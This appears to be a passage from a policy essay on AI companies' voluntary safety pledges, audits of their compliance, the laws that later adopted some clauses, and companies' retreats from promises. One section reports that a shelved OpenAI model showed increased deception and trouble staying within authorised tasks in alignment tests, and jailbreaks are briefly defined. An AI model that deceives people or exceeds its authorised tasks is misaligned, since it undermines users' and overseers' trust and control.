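A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. They acknowledge that only the sixth commitment required publication, and that a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. They still scored undisclosed action as zero because the companies had made their promises publicly and could raise their scores by publishing more. Some signatories also had few weights to guard, since they mostly used other companies' models.

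The average of 53% is therefore better read as the share of promises that companies could show they had kept, and they may have kept more. But the scoring was generous where evidence did exist. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Some promises were vague enough that companies could easily meet their wording. A year after the first pledges, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for finding flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman thought these programmes still arguably complied.

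These results don't show that the pledge changed any company's conduct, because the audit has no baseline from before July 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments, which would be a selection effect.

### The promise to stop

The Seoul pledge went further. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 companies, including Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework would define when a model's risks became intolerable and explain what the company would do then. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy the model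 at all.

But each company set its own thresholds, judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and could change its approach later if it published its reasons. No company was known to have a model close to such a threshold in May 2024, so the promise to stop required no immediate sacrifice.

Publication is the easiest part to check. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six had published nothing, and IBM and Samsung had published only related documents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including the three Chinese signatories, as having failed to honour the commitment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul. Most of the other nine published theirs around the February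 2025 deadline, which is fairly good evidence that the pledge caused them to publish.

The frameworks were weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so higher scores were achievable with existing practices. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Most described pausing development with phrases such as "may consider", which makes it hard to say what would break the promise.

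These scores are not comparable with those for the White House pledge, because Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had kept their promises, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how much the companies had promised. A company whose framework promises little might still be careful in practice. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies far from the frontier can write ambitious frameworks because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, for example, scored 38% on governance, against 12% for Google DeepMind.

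Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out. Anthropic and G42 promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance, but Anthropic limited its review to whether it followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

### Which clauses became law

Companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for the new AI laws in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have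 trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law.

| Promise or addition | EU Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Goes to the EU's AI Office | Company must publish it | Company must publish it |
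| Protecting weights | Code sets security goals | Framework must describe the protection | Framework must describe the protection |
| Reporting on new models | Report to the AI Office | Public report at release | Public report at release |
| Not releasing a model that is too dangerous | In the code | Absent | In the 2025 bill, but not in the amended version |
| Reporting serious incidents (new) | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
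| Maximum fine (new) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

A 2024 California law dealt with watermarking separately. It requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and sound and to offer a free tool for detecting them, much as companies had promised the White House.

Governments quickly turned companies' promises to produce safety documents into formal rules, but did little to formalize the promise to stop if a model's risks are unacceptable. Only the EU code includes that promise, and it lets the company judge first whether a risk is acceptable. California and New York require companies to explain how they handle catastrophic risks but do not forbid them to release a dangerous model.

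California's law helps with one weakness of the Seoul pledge, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. But Stelling and colleagues note that the law fines a company for violating its own framework, and that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law in December 2025 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document, so violating the older policy may not break the law.

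The reporting rules have gaps too. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite a comparison which found that neither California nor the EU requires companies to report near misses, and that the two use different categories of harm. In the paper's own survey of 20 jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, only the EU had imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

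California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht, a critic of the EU's approach, who argues that repeated delays have weakened the AI Act and that enforcing it against leading developers would be politically fragile.

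The US federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

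### Companies that took promises back

Some retreats came while lawmakers were still copying the pledges.

| Company and date | Earlier promise | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | Not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | A general promise to follow international law and human rights |
| xAI, August 2025 | To have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency | It "may" share documents with outside testers and "may" notify law enforcement |
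| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Three named councils to review risks | An "appropriate governance function", and permission to weigh added risk against what competitors have released |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | To pause development if its safeguards were not ready | Public risk reports and safety goals, with no promise to pause alone |

Google had made its weapons promise to the public, rather than to a government, in 2018 after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. When Google removed the promise, two senior executives cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, later described the industry's turn to military work as an emerging risk.

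Stelling and colleagues documented the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind and found no clear justification for them. Both companies revised their frameworks in the weeks before SB 53 became law. They may have expected fines for breaking precise promises, but competition would explain the changes equally well.

Anthropic's retreat matters most because its promise, written in September 2023 before the Seoul summit, was the clearest. The company's explanation in effect described Schelling's many-person prisoner's dilemma. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed the lack of effective regulation.

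In terms of the earlier signing model, the loss from keeping the promise grew as Anthropic's AI models became more powerful and valuable, while the penalty for withdrawing was mostly criticism. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such promises were worthless. Yet five months later the Future of Life Institute again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of any company. Its reviewers were judging much more than this one promise, but the damage to the company's reputation seems to have been limited.

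Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's lengthy explanation of its revision with the other revisions. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do itself, and provides for outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met one goal, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. Dated goals are easier to check than a promise to pause under conditions that the company itself judges. But this goal required only research effort, whereas a pause could lose Anthropic its place in the market.

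### Two releases held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the *Wall Street Journal* had also described increased deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

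This is better evidence of restraint than a high audit score, because OpenAI gave up a launch it wanted. The decision fits the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks the company cannot control. But OpenAI applied its own standard, and nobody has shown that it came from Seoul. Customers might also have rejected a model that deceived them or exceeded its instructions. The delay was fairly short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

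Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic went further on 30 November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, the company had abandoned its formal promise to pause development, so that promise cannot have forced the decision. The new pause is also narrower than the one it had promised, because a company can keep training models and using them internally without releasing them. In early December, it was too soon to know how much revenue the pause would cost or whether competitors would follow.

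Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that such choices spread through a "Race to the Top". In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. A norm could plausibly spread this way among firms that compete for the same few researchers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first one. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and competition was also Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause.

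### Did the pledges lead to the laws?

On a hopeful reading, the pledges prepared the way for regulation. In the UK government's announcement of the Seoul pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks said the pledge would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Lawmakers later required the same kind of document that the companies had promised to write, which made it hard for the companies to call the requirement impractical.

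However, the pledges cannot explain why the EU legislated. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament voted for rules on general-purpose models a month before the first White House pledge. The pledges and frameworks probably influenced the details of the later code more than the decision to regulate.

A second reading is that legislators wrote down what the leading companies were already doing. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. This reading fits the American state laws best. Those laws still matter because companies can easily abandon voluntary practices, as the retreats of 2025 and 2026 show. A large developer in California can no longer legally stop publishing a framework, as it could under the Seoul pledge.

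The third reading is that the pledges delayed stronger law. A good candidate is SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that would have required outside audits and forbidden developers to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit. But he objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and he did not argue that the companies' pledges made it unnecessary.

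Companies have tried to use compliance with one set of rules to avoid another. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as complying with the state's requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Firms also try to shape the rules directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought a bill drafted by Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company promised to revise it.

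Malhotra and colleagues' experiments make it reasonable to suspect crowding out, but there is little direct evidence that it happened here. The second reading explains most of what the American states enacted, and the first helps explain why they could act so quickly. Under either reading, there is little reason to expect that the promise to stop will become law in the United States without a new political push. Amodei was arguing for one in November 2026, and his proposals included outside evaluators working inside AI companies and legal limits on the pace of development. Anthropic had already admitted such evaluators voluntarily, and he writes that a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry.
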